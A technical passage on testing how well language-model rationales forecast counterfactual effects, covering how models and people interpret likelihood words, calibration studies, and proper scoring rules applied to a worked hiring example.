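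The choice of likelihood word may also depend on the source of the doubt. Gülden Ülkümen and colleagues reported in 2016 that writers in the *New York Times* tended to use "likely" and "chance" with numbers and outside evidence, and "confident" and "sure" for personal judgements, including judgements about past events that someone could look up. A model that writes that it is "fairly confident" that experience drove the choice might therefore be making a different kind of statement from one that calls this "likely". The norms for "likely" come mostly from its use with numbers and outside evidence, so they may suit claims about repeated runs better than claims about one answer.

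Almost every group of people ranks "very likely" above "likely" and "likely" above "possible", so this order is the finding that should carry over most safely to language models. The exact percentages are less secure, and the adjustments for severity and politeness depend on social motives that a model may lack. Whether language models read and use these words as people do is a separate empirical question.

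The following values are a starting point, chosen by judgement from the human evidence.

| Wording | Central value | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| "very likely" | 85% | 75–95% |
| "likely", "probably" | 70% | 55–85% |
| "possibly", "perhaps", "may have", "might have" | 40% | 15–70% |
| "unlikely" | 25% | 10–40% |

The value for "unlikely" is lower than the 35% from Mosteller and Youtz's rule because the average best estimates in Wintle and colleagues' experiment were 29% for sentences from the reports and 22% for the word alone. For "likely", those averages were 73% and 75%. But an earlier study of sentences from climate reports found an average of 54% for "likely", so the range for that word starts low. The third row is the least certain because it groups words that people may distinguish. Its range is wide enough to include both the clinical figure for "possible" and the pooled average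 for "perhaps".

With these values, "her references may have played a role" translates to a 40% probability that the true effect of removing the references is at least 4 points. A single claim of this kind cannot test that figure. If a tester collected 100 such claims and measured each effect precisely, about 40 should hold under the central value, but any number between 15 and 70 would be compatible with how people use "may".

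## How language models read and use likelihood words

A language model can write the rationale, read it for the test, or both. A tester with thousands of rationales will usually want a model to read them, because human readers are slow and expensive. The human norms for "likely" and "possible" apply to the test only if models read and choose these words much as people do.

### Reading a word as a number

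Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models for the probability of an event described by each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". Some models had reversed the scale in early trials, so the prompt stated that 0 means the event will definitely not happen and 100 means it definitely will. In one version of the prompt, models had to answer with a single whole number. In another, they also had to give three or four sentences of reasoning. Each model answered each version 10 times per expression.

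The researchers compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. Averaged across models, the readings followed the same order as people's and were almost identical for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models read as about 51% and people as about 37%. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word. Part of the gap may come from the choice of benchmark, since *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how models express uncertainty in words, gives a human average of 42% for "possible", with readings from 17% to 89%.

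Most of the models' other readings were also higher than the human ones, but by less. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models, so the models read these two words roughly 5 points higher on average. They read "very likely" and "very unlikely" between 1 and 2 points higher on average. These differences are small compared with the disagreement between people. Eleven of the 19 models came from OpenAI, so the averages mostly describe one company's products.

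The paper's abstract highlights an upward bias for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the evidence that these words shift more than positive ones is only suggestive. The extra shift averaged 2.1 points (median 0.9, *p* = 0.05) and was no longer significant when the models had to explain their numbers. Correcting for this difference would probably mean correcting for noise.

Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent across repeated answers, but it also increased disagreement between models. Among the exceptions, GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, sometimes rated "impossible" at 50% because it had no context, and at least once at 90% because it had reversed the scale. Another small model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated "almost certain" at 1% after estimating how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing. Several larger models became less consistent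 on "possible", perhaps because their reasoning led to different senses of the word on different runs.

If a single model reads every rationale and explains its numbers, the results will be repeatable, but another model might give different results just as repeatably. Using several models would reveal these differences. Saving their explanations would also help, since it is much easier to diagnose why a model assigned 1% to "almost certain" when its reasoning is available.

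### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model's readings agree with its own choice of words. In their *round-trip test*, the model receives a number between 0 and 100 and names a word or short phrase for that probability. In a separate query, it receives the phrase and gives a number for it. If it turns 70 into "likely" and "likely" into 80, the round-trip error is 10 points. The researchers drew 30 numbers at random and made five round trips with each, so every model made 150. If *xᵢ* is the number the model received on trip *i* and *yᵢ* is the number it returned, the average error over *N* trips is

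error = (1/*N*) Σ |*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*|

This figure can be compared with the error of a model that ignores the phrase and always answers 50. That error would be about 25, because numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100 are on average 25 points from 50. Even a perfectly consistent model has some error if it uses only a few numbers. A model that returns *k* different numbers does best by dividing the scale into *k* equal bands and answering with the middle of each. Each band is 100/*k* points wide, and the average distance from its middle is a quarter of that, so the expected error is at least 25/*k*.

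| Model | Different numbers returned | Lowest expected error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest error of the 19 models and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, had the highest. Four models did worse than always answering 50: Llama 3 8B, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen 14B and Mistral 7B. For Mistral 7B, the pairing of numbers sent and returned was indistinguishable from a random shuffle. Smaller models seem to make larger errors, since the error rose from 4.6 for GPT-5 to 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano, though each family included only a few models. A tester who wants to save money by using a small model to read a large batch of rationales should run this check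 on it first.

A low error shows that a model uses likelihood words consistently, but not that it uses them as people do. A model that turned 30 into "likely" and "likely" back into 30 would have no error. If the same model writes and reads the rationales, the test can miss this mismatch, and the employer who reads "likely" in the ordinary way will still be misled.

None of the studies in this section covers degree words, but the round trip would work well for testing these words. A tester could tell a model that removing a factor lowered a rate from 80% to 63%, ask for a phrase describing how much the factor mattered, and then ask separately what drop the phrase implies.

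### When the reader already has an opinion

Petridis and colleagues presented each word without a surrounding sentence. In a rationale, the word qualifies a claim, which the reader may find plausible or absurd. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether the claim's plausibility changes how models read the word.

In one experiment, 94 people read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and estimated how probable Maria thinks it is. The statements were chosen so that readers would have no opinion of their own about them. The experiment covered 14 expressions of likelihood, and 10 language models answered the same kind of question. Seven of the models matched the most common human answers better than the average individual did. Google's Gemini was on average about 4 points from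 the human mean for each expression, compared with 9 points for a typical person. The models' answers were also much more concentrated than people's, so a single model can be used to estimate how the average reader interprets an expression, but not how much readers disagree.

The researchers then used statements that most people know to be true or false, for example about which city is the capital of Peru. Across the six best models, the average reading was 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones, although the truth should make no difference because the question is still what the speaker thinks. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. The gap was far smaller in people's readings. In a further check on 400 statements from school science questions, nine of the 10 models showed the same bias, with gaps from about 6 to 17 points.

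In an example from ordinary use, Belem and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists believed something was "probable". ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" that human activities drive climate change, but that the study suggests a "possible link" between early vaccination and autism. ChatGPT's own estimate of how likely each claim was had replaced the uncertainty that the passage attributed to the scientists.

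A reader of rationales could make the same mistake. Suppose it considers experience a plausible reason for a hiring decision and application order an implausible one. It might then read "likely because of her experience" as 80% and "likely because her application came first" as 60%. If experience really does matter more often than order, the forecasts will look good even if the writer used "likely" at random. The rationale would then get credit for the reader's knowledge of hiring.

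The bias also leads sceptical readers to discount honest admissions. If a model says it "likely" preferred candidate A because her application came first, such a reader will give the admission less weight, though an auditor would want to hear about exactly this kind of influence. Belem and colleagues tested general knowledge rather than claims about causes, so the size of the bias in rationales is unknown, though it would be surprising if there were none.

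A tester can keep a factor's plausibility from biasing the number by replacing its name, such as "her experience", with "factor 1" before the reader assigns a number to the likelihood word. The tester can also have the reader only fill in the slots and take every number from a written table. To measure this bias, the tester can swap the names of two factors in a rationale, leave the hedges in place, and check whether the numbers change.

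How the question is phrased also matters. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave models a statement such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked for the model's own probability that they would launch first. This question lets the model's own opinion affect the answer, whereas Belem and colleagues asked only about the speaker's. Tang and colleagues compared the answers with a survey of 123 people on 17 expressions. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of them and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from the survey's, and USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) puts the chatbots higher, at 80% against 65% for people. GPT-4 and the survey agreed closely on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

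This result is closer than it looks to the better matches the other two studies found. Tang and colleagues counted statistically significant differences, some of them only 5 or 10 points, while the other studies measured the size of the gap. They also used a different human benchmark, older models than Petridis and colleagues did, and a question whose answer could reflect the model's own opinion. All three studies support using the ranking of likelihood words, but not trusting a model's reading of "likely" to within 5 points.

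Tang and colleagues also translated their prompts into Chinese. For "we doubt", the median moved by 40 points with GPT-4 and by 65 with GPT-3.5. One possible reason is that the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which implies that a claim is likely. A mapping made for English rationales therefore needs checking before use in another language.

### Choosing a word when no number is given

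To use "likely" well, a writer must know that it means about 70% and also choose it for claims that are about 70% probable. Tang and colleagues tested a simple version of this skill by giving GPT-4 a list of 20 measurements and asking it to complete a sentence about the next one. In one example, 12 of 20 heights were below 99, and GPT-4 had to choose one of five phrases, from "is almost certainly" to "is almost certainly not", to say how likely the next height was to be below 99. It did better than chance on all four measures of consistency, but fell well short of a perfect score on most. It scored nearly perfectly on only one, which checked that it never chose a weaker word as the probability rose, and it did so by choosing the same word every time.

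Researchers have used ordinary question answering to study how well hedges predict accuracy when a model has no list of measurements to consult, as when it writes a rationale. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer questions from seven datasets and express their confidence in words. For each phrase, they calculated the share of answers containing it that were correct, and used that share to predict accuracy on new questions. The calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, was about 8 points on new questions from the same dataset and 18 on questions from a different one. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21.

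Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked whether a model's uncertainty phrases track its own confidence, whether or not its answers are right. They estimated confidence by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new responses did not contradict the original sentence. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, a phrase's average confidence carried over fairly well within a dataset and less well between datasets, and the averages for different phrases were close together.

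The order of the phrases looked more stable in this study, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for most models. Much of that stability came from counting the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it held steady for one small model. Whether a model hedged at all therefore seems more informative than which hedge it used. In the running example, the difference between an unhedged "because of her experience" and "her references may have played a role" probably carries some information, while the difference between "possibly" and "perhaps" may carry none.

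These experiments concern factual answers, and a model could hedge differently about its own reasons. A tester has to use counterfactual edits to measure how often "likely because of" holds. The results also suggest measuring this separately for each kind of task, since a rate found for job applications may not apply to medical questions.

### Whose meaning counts

When the probability attached to "likely" differs between the writing model's usage, the public's usage and the record of outcomes, the tester has to choose which one to use, and each choice tests something different.

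The argument for using the writing model's own meaning is that a prediction should be judged by what its author meant. If a model consistently reads "likely" as 80%, scoring its "likely" as 65% tests a forecast it never made. Its meaning is also easy to obtain with a prompt like the one Petridis and colleagues used. But a model's answer about what "likely" means may have little to do with when it writes the word. Liu and Cohan found unstable usage, which is a good reason to doubt that the model's stated meaning matches its use of the word.

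Public norms protect the person who relies on the rationale. An employer who reads "very likely" will act on its ordinary meaning because they cannot see what the model means by it. A public mapping is also fixed before the test, so nobody can adjust it to favour a particular model. But it penalises a model that uses words consistently in its own way. Liu and colleagues point out that people also differ in how they interpret these words, and that unusual usage can still be useful if it is consistent.

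The remaining option is to fit the numbers to the model's record. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compared this with public norms by scoring the same words twice, once with percentages from a survey of 123 people and once with each word's average accuracy on a separate set of questions. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, fitted the values for all the words together. If *c* is the average value of the likelihood words in an answer, and *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, their method looks for the values that make the average of

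−*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*)

as small as possible, with an extra term that pulls similarly spelled phrases towards each other. This penalises high values on wrong answers and low values on right ones.

The fitted values can differ greatly from the human ones. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, "very likely" had a fitted value of 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, while "I think" had 0.710, compared with 0.630. "Likely" had the lowest value in the table, 0.000. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the table runs from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests the values were rescaled. Still, the fitted table separated right answers from wrong ones better than the human one did. On a set of school mathematics problems, the human values gave GPT-4o an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing, and the fitted values raised it to about 0.6.

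Fitting can hide a model's misleading use of likelihood words by redefining them. For example, two hypothetical models could be scored against public values of 70% for "likely" and 40% for "possibly".

| | "Likely" claims that hold | "Possibly" claims that hold |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 90% | 60% |
| Overconfident model | 50% | 20% |

Under public norms, both models are off by 20 points on both words, so the cautious model is penalized as much for its unusual usage as the overconfident model is for overstatement. Under fitted values, both are perfectly calibrated, so the score doesn't show that the overconfident model's "likely" misled the employer who trusted it. A tester can avoid both mistakes by reporting the difference between each model's fitted values for the two words and the signed gap between its fitted values and the public ones. The first, 30 points for each model, shows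 how much information the choice of word carries. The second shows whether an ordinary reader would be misled and in which direction.

Fitting also requires a record of reasonable length. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, a word takes its public value only if the model never used it on the separate questions, so a word used once gets a value of 0% or 100%. A gentler rule blends the two sources. If the public value is *p*, and *h* of the model's *n* claims with that word held, the blended value is

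(*mp* + *h*) / (*m* + *n*)

where *m* is the number of claims that the public value counts for. With *p* at 70%, *m* at 20 and a record of 12 out of 30, "likely" comes out at 52%. As the record grows, the public value matters less. The tester should choose *m* in advance and fit the values on claims that play no part in the final test.

Another option is to keep the public meanings of likelihood words and correct the writer. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, represent each phrase as a distribution over probabilities and calibrate by changing which phrase the writer uses. They intend the method for radiologists as well as models. Under the sample mapping for likelihood words, the overconfident model would have to replace "likely" with "possibly", and "possibly" with "unlikely". The cautious model would move up to "very likely" and "likely". An employer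 could then read both models' rationales using the words' ordinary meanings.

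## Combining size and certainty into a forecast and scoring it

The sample mappings give each degree word a range of effects and each likelihood word a probability. To turn a claim into a forecast, a tester considers the case in which the factor mattered and the case in which it did not, and weights them by the probability of each. If *p* is the probability that the factor mattered, *g*(*d*) is the distribution of its effect *d* if it did, and *h*(*d*) is the distribution if it did not, the forecast is the *mixture*

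*f*(*d*) = *p* *g*(*d*) + (1 − *p*) *h*(*d*)

The likelihood word determines *p*, and the degree word determines *g*. Neither word determines *h*. It is a narrow curve around zero because a factor that "did not matter" could still move the rate by a point or two.

### Why one expected value is not enough

Multiplying *p* by the typical effect would give a single number that is easier to handle but loses most of the forecast. The two claims in this table have the same expected drop, and their values all lie within the ranges of the sample mappings.

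| Wording | Probability that it mattered | Effect if it did | Expected drop | Chance of a drop of 30 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "likely a small role" | 0.75 | 12 points | 9 points | 0 |
| "possibly the main reason" | 0.2 | 45 points | 9 points | 0.2 |

Suppose an employer would repeat the whole screening if the order of the applications were worth 30 points. "The order likely played a small role" gives the employer no reason to repeat it, but "the order was possibly the main reason" implies a one-in-five chance that repeating it is necessary. Both forecasts have an expected drop of 9 points, so a tester who kept only the expected value would give both the best possible mark if the drop were 9 points, even though neither forecast assigns any probability to that result.

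### From the wording to the forecast

The procedure for a single claim has five steps.

1. Take *p* from the likelihood word. If the certainty slot is empty, the mapping still needs a value, since models also make unhedged claims that are wrong. The running example uses 0.9, slightly above the 0.85 for "very likely".
2. Take *g* from the degree word. A convenient choice is a bell curve centred on the middle of the word's range, with four-fifths of its weight inside the range. Its standard deviation is then half the width of the range divided by 1.28.
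3. Mix *g* with *h* in the proportions *p* and 1 − *p*.
4. Add sampling noise. With 30 runs of each version, the standard error of a measured effect is about 11 points. The squares of independent spreads add up, so a standard deviation of 16 points becomes √(16² + 11²), or about 19.
5. Write everything down, run the edit and score the forecast against the measured effect.

These steps give the following forecasts for the running example. Figures after "±" are standard deviations. In all three cases, the curve for "did not matter" becomes 0 ± 11 points once the noise is included.

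| Claim | *p* | True effect if it mattered | Measured effect if it mattered | Chance of a measured drop of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mainly" (experience) | 0.9 | 52 ± 16 | 52 ± 19 | 79% |
| "partly" (certificate) | 0.9 | 24 ± 12 | 24 ± 17 | 33% |
| "may have played a role" (references) | 0.4 | 26 ± 17 | 26 ± 20 | 17% |

The sample mapping's four-in-five rate now applies only to factors that did matter. Over all unhedged claims, including the wrong ones, the ranges would contain the actual effect about 72% of the time. The bell curves also give a little probability to drops of more than 80 points, which are impossible here.

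A program can use simulation instead of the bell curves. It randomly sets whether the factor mattered, with probability *p* that it did, and draws an effect from *g* or *h*, discarding impossible values. It then simulates 30 runs at the original rate and 30 at the lowered rate and records the difference. Ten thousand repetitions give a good approximation of the forecast.

The noise matters most for the weakest claims. The references had a measured effect of 3 points with a standard error of 11, so nobody can tell whether the true effect reached 4 points, the threshold for "played a role". The tester therefore cannot score that yes-or-no claim, but can score a forecast of the measured effect, which is known exactly.

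### What makes a scoring rule proper

The scores used here are penalties, so a lower score is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea of a proper rule to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". If *S*(*P*, *Q*) is the average penalty for stating the forecast *P* when outcomes follow the distribution *Q*, a rule is proper if

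*S*(*Q*, *Q*) ≤ *S*(*P*, *Q*)

for every *P* and *Q*. It is *strictly* proper if only the true distribution achieves the minimum.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this condition. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, give the example of the absolute error, |*p* − *y*|, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is *p* + *q* − 2*pq*. When a claim has a 40% chance of being true, the expected penalty is 0.48 for stating 40% but only 0.40 for stating 0%. A model that wrote "may have played a role" about such a claim would therefore score better on average by denying the role altogether.

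Counting right and wrong answers is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this count, called *zero-one loss*, depends only on which side of 50% the forecast lies. Forecasts of 51% and 99% therefore earn the same score. Tests that ask an observer to name the model's next choice have this weakness.

### Three strictly proper rules

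The *Brier score* suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether the drop was at least 30 points. It is the squared error of the probability:

Brier = (*p* − *y*)²

If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. No forecaster can avoid the term *q*(1 − *q*).

The *logarithmic score* is

log score = −log *f*(*y*)

where *f*(*y*) is the probability, or the probability density, that the forecast gave to the outcome *y*. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a forecast that gave the outcome twice as much probability as a rival scores one bit better. The rule ignores the probabilities of "events that could have happened but did not", as *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) puts it. It is severe on overconfidence. If a reader takes "mainly" to rule out any drop below 32 points, a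 single drop of 31 gives an infinite penalty. Mixing in the curve around zero and the sampling noise prevents this.

The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, suits a forecast of the whole distribution. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the forecast gives to a drop of *x* points or less, then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

where **1**{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the measured drop *y* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. The integrand is the Brier score for the threshold *x*, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds. Its unit is the percentage point, and for a forecast consisting of a single number it equals the absolute error. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) notes that it is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, which covers any forecast of a drop in points. Waghmare and Ziegel also give an equivalent form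 that is easier to use with mixtures and simulations:

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

Here *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from the forecast. The score is the average distance from the draws to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws.

A tester using a few categories, such as "no effect", "small" and "large", can score forecasts with the *ranked probability score*, which adds up the Brier scores at the category boundaries. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) points out that this score penalises probability far from the true category more than probability next to it. If the effect was large, a forecast of "small" does better than a forecast of "no effect", whereas the logarithmic score would penalise both equally.

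*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) objects that the CRPS favours outcomes near the median of the forecast, however little probability the forecast put there. This affects hedged claims in particular. Suppose a claim implies an even chance of a 50-point drop or none, with 11 points of noise around each. A measured drop of 25 points then gets a better CRPS (9.5) than a drop of 0 or 50 (13.8), although the forecast gave each of those more than six times the density it gave to 25. The logarithmic score rates 0 and 50 as better than 25.

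The same paper recommends always including the logarithmic score, partly because the comparison between two forecasts stays the same if the tester restates every effect on another scale, such as odds instead of percentage points. Under the CRPS, a different forecast may score better after such a change.

### The running example in full

To interpret a score of 5 points, the tester needs to know what score someone could have achieved without the rationale. Karvonen and colleagues make this comparison with a predictor that sees only the transcript. The simplest baseline for the running example is an observer who knows that the model prefers candidate A but not why. This observer gives every factor a 50% chance of mattering and, if it matters, a measured effect of 30 ± 22 points. Each factor then has a 25% chance of producing a measured drop of 30 points or more.

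For experience, the measured drop was 50 points. Draws from the rationale's forecast are on average 18.7 points from that value and 26.9 points from each other. The CRPS is the first distance minus half the second, or 18.7 − 13.4 = 5.3. The other CRPS values in the table are calculated the same way from the forecasts above. The logarithmic scores are in bits, for densities per percentage point, so only the differences between them are meaningful.

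| Factor (measured drop) | Brier at 30 points: rationale | Baseline | Log score: rationale | Baseline | CRPS: rationale | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience (50) | 0.04 | 0.56 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 24.4 |
| Certificate (17) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| References (3) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.23 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 12.3 |

The rationale has the better average score under all three rules. Mitchell and Ferro express such a comparison as *skill*, the fraction of the gap between the baseline's score and a perfect score that a forecaster closes. A perfect CRPS is 0, so the rationale's skill in CRPS is 1 − 4.9/12.3, or 60%. Most of the advantage comes from the phrase "mainly because of her experience".

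The Brier score and the CRPS rank the two forecasts for the certificate differently. "Partly" implied a 33% chance of a drop of at least 30 points, which did not happen, so the baseline's 25% has the better Brier score. But "partly" also implied a 73% chance of a drop of at least 10 points, which did happen, and the baseline gave this only 50%. The CRPS counts both thresholds, and the rationale's forecast scores better on it. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so a tester has to choose the rule, and any threshold, before seeing the results.

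The baseline matters just as much. Someone who knows about hiring would expect experience to matter. If the observer raises the baseline probability that experience matters from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else, the baseline's score for experience improves from 24.4 to 13.9, and the rationale's skill falls from 60% to 44%. With the 50% baseline, the rationale gets an extra 16 percentage points of credit for something any recruiter could have guessed.

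Factors that the rationale omits can also be scored. If omitting a factor implies a 10% chance that it mattered, with the same range as "played a role", the forecast for the effect of the applications' order gets a CRPS of 30.2 against the measured 40 points, compared with 16.9 for the uninformed baseline. Including this fourth factor cuts the rationale's skill against that baseline from 60% to 16%, because the loss from this omission cancels most of the gain from the three stated reasons.

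A single rationale cannot establish much either way. Even an observer who knew the true effects exactly would get an average CRPS of about 6 points, because of the noise from 30 runs. The rationale's 4.9 is better than that, so luck must have played a part. Its forecasts were also wide enough that their average score would be 11.5 if outcomes followed the forecast distributions exactly. Three results close to the centre are only weak evidence that the ranges in the sample mapping may be too wide. With 300 runs of each version, the average score of an observer who knew the true effects would fall to about 2 points.

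The three results are not independent either, because the tester compares every edit with the same 30 runs of the complete application. If the true starting rate is 73% and candidate A was lucky to win 24 of those runs, all three measured drops are about 7 points too large. A serious test therefore needs many rationales about different inputs. The tester can then average the differences between the rationale's score and the baseline's across inputs and calculate the standard error of that average.

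### When readers disagree about a word

These scores assume a single reader with a single mapping, but people give the same word different numbers. If their readings of a word have mean *m* and variance *v*, the average of their Brier scores is

average of (*r* − *y*)² = (*m* − *y*)² + *v*

where *r* is an individual reading. The average reader therefore does worse than the average reading by exactly *v*, whatever the outcome. A standard deviation of 0.15 costs 0.0225, which is more than a third of the rationale's average Brier score of 0.06 in the table. The spreads of 13 points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely" in Wintle and colleagues' experiment correspond to costs of 0.017 and 0.044.

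The same holds for whole distributions, since the CRPS adds up Brier scores. Averaging the readers' forecasts before scoring removes this penalty, and is right for a tester who wants to know what information the rationale contains. But an employer reads the rationale alone and has only one interpretation, so the average of the individual scores is a better estimate of how well the rationale would serve them.

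This procedure has a precedent in research on human forecasts. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) extracted 237 predicted events from 14 political forecasts by intelligence agencies and commercial publishers. Several readers set aside their own beliefs and recorded the probability each document seemed to assign to each event, and the researchers averaged these readings. Other people, who had not seen the documents, judged whether the events had happened. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) later used the method to compare analysts' written reports with a prediction market.

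The three people who read all 14 documents agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement). Some consistently inferred higher probabilities than others, with the largest gap between averages of 71% and 62%. They agreed less on individual sentences. One sentence said that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, and the readers put the probability that it would do so at 70%, 30% and 50%. If it had, the mean of their readings would have scored 0.25, while their individual scores would have averaged 0.277. The difference is the variance of the readings, 0.027.

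The probabilities inferred from the documents had a mean absolute error of 0.356, not much better than the 0.5 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. But events with a given inferred probability happened about as often as that probability implied, with an average gap of 11 percentage points. Lehner and colleagues attribute the large error to the documents' writers leaving out obvious predictions and mostly describing things they considered fairly probable. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who reports only events with a 75% chance will have an average absolute error of 0.375.

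Rationales are similarly selective, because a model names the factors it presents as relevant and leaves out hundreds that plainly were not. A raw score therefore depends partly on how hard the chosen claims were to predict, and only a baseline for the same claims can correct for this.

The study's outcomes were also uncertain. When two judges both ruled on whether an event had happened, they agreed 79% of the time, which implies that each was right about 88% of the time. Correcting for this barely changed the results. Outcome error is easier to handle when testing rationales, because its size depends on the number of runs.

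### Keeping a range instead of a number

No method of scoring the sample mapping's whole range for "may", 15% to 70%, has every desirable property, though scoring the range might seem more honest than scoring its central value of 40%.

Scoring the midpoint is the obvious method. Mitchell and Ferro studied forecasters who have a precise probability in mind but must choose from a fixed set of adjoining ranges, as weather services often do. They proved that the midpoint's Brier score is proper only if all the ranges are equally wide. Suppose the choices are 0–20% and 20–100%, with midpoints of 10% and 60%. A forecaster who believes 30% should choose the upper range, but 30 is closer to 10 than to 60, so the lower range has the better expected score. For a range from *a* to *b*, they propose

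(*y* − *a*)(*y* − *b*)

which is proper for ranges of any width. In the example, the expected score at 30% is 0.24 for the lower range and 0.14 for the upper one, so the forecaster has a reason to choose correctly.

When Mitchell and Ferro applied the improper midpoint rule to British and Australian rain forecasts, it gave forecasters a reason to state the wrong range in roughly 0 to 15% of cases, but measured skill hardly changed. The formula would work for the American intelligence agencies' list, whose ranges touch without overlapping, but not for the sample mapping, in which "possibly" overlaps with both "unlikely" and "likely".

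The problem is harder if the writer's belief is itself a range rather than a precise probability. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) begins with a rule that scores a range from *a* to *b* by its more favourable end. The penalty is (1 − *b*)² if the event happens and *a*² if it does not. A range from 0 to 100% then always gets a perfect score, so a forecaster does best by giving a range that conveys no information.

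Adding the width of the range as a further penalty leads to the opposite problem. The range from 25% to 75% receives a penalty of 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16 whatever happens, while a plain 50% receives 1/4. A forecaster who believed the range would always do better to state 50%. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no adjustment can solve this, because no continuous scoring rule that gives a single number is strictly proper for ranges. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that the philosophical view that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy conflicts with the view that a rational belief can be an imprecise range.

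Seidenfeld and colleagues do find a rule that works, but it gives two scores instead of one. The first is a Brier-type score for the lower end of the range. The second is a similar score for the upper end, and it counts only if two forecasts tie on the first. Under this rule, a cautious forecaster, who judges each option by its worst expected result, does best only by stating the true range. The method fails if someone adds the two scores, but averaging over many rationales requires a single total.

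Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, argue that a forecaster with a range of beliefs lacks the information to choose between reports, since one report may be better under some of those beliefs and worse under others. They prove that without further guidance, any proper scoring rule must give every forecast the same score. They propose that the forecast's user announce how they will turn a range into a decision, for instance by averaging or by preparing for the worst case. If the user announces one fixed method, honesty is a best strategy but not the only one. To make it the only one, the user announces the probabilities of several methods and picks one at random after receiving the forecast.

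The central value in a written mapping is an announcement of this kind, because everyone can see in advance that the tester will treat the range for "may" as 40%. It is therefore simplest to score the central value, publish the range beside it, and accept that the score doesn't measure whether the range was the right width.

### Scores that use only the order

The correlation tests avoid most of these choices. The measure Siegel and colleagues use does not depend on the level of the numbers, and a rank correlation uses only the order of the words. This is an advantage because the order of degree words is better supported than any exact values for them.

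If the measured drops were 6, 5 and 4 points, the correlation would barely change, but the rationale's average CRPS would rise from 4.9 to 14.5, much worse than the uninformed baseline's 5.9. The score would worsen because "mainly" led the reader to expect a drop of about 52 points from a factor whose measured drop was 6.

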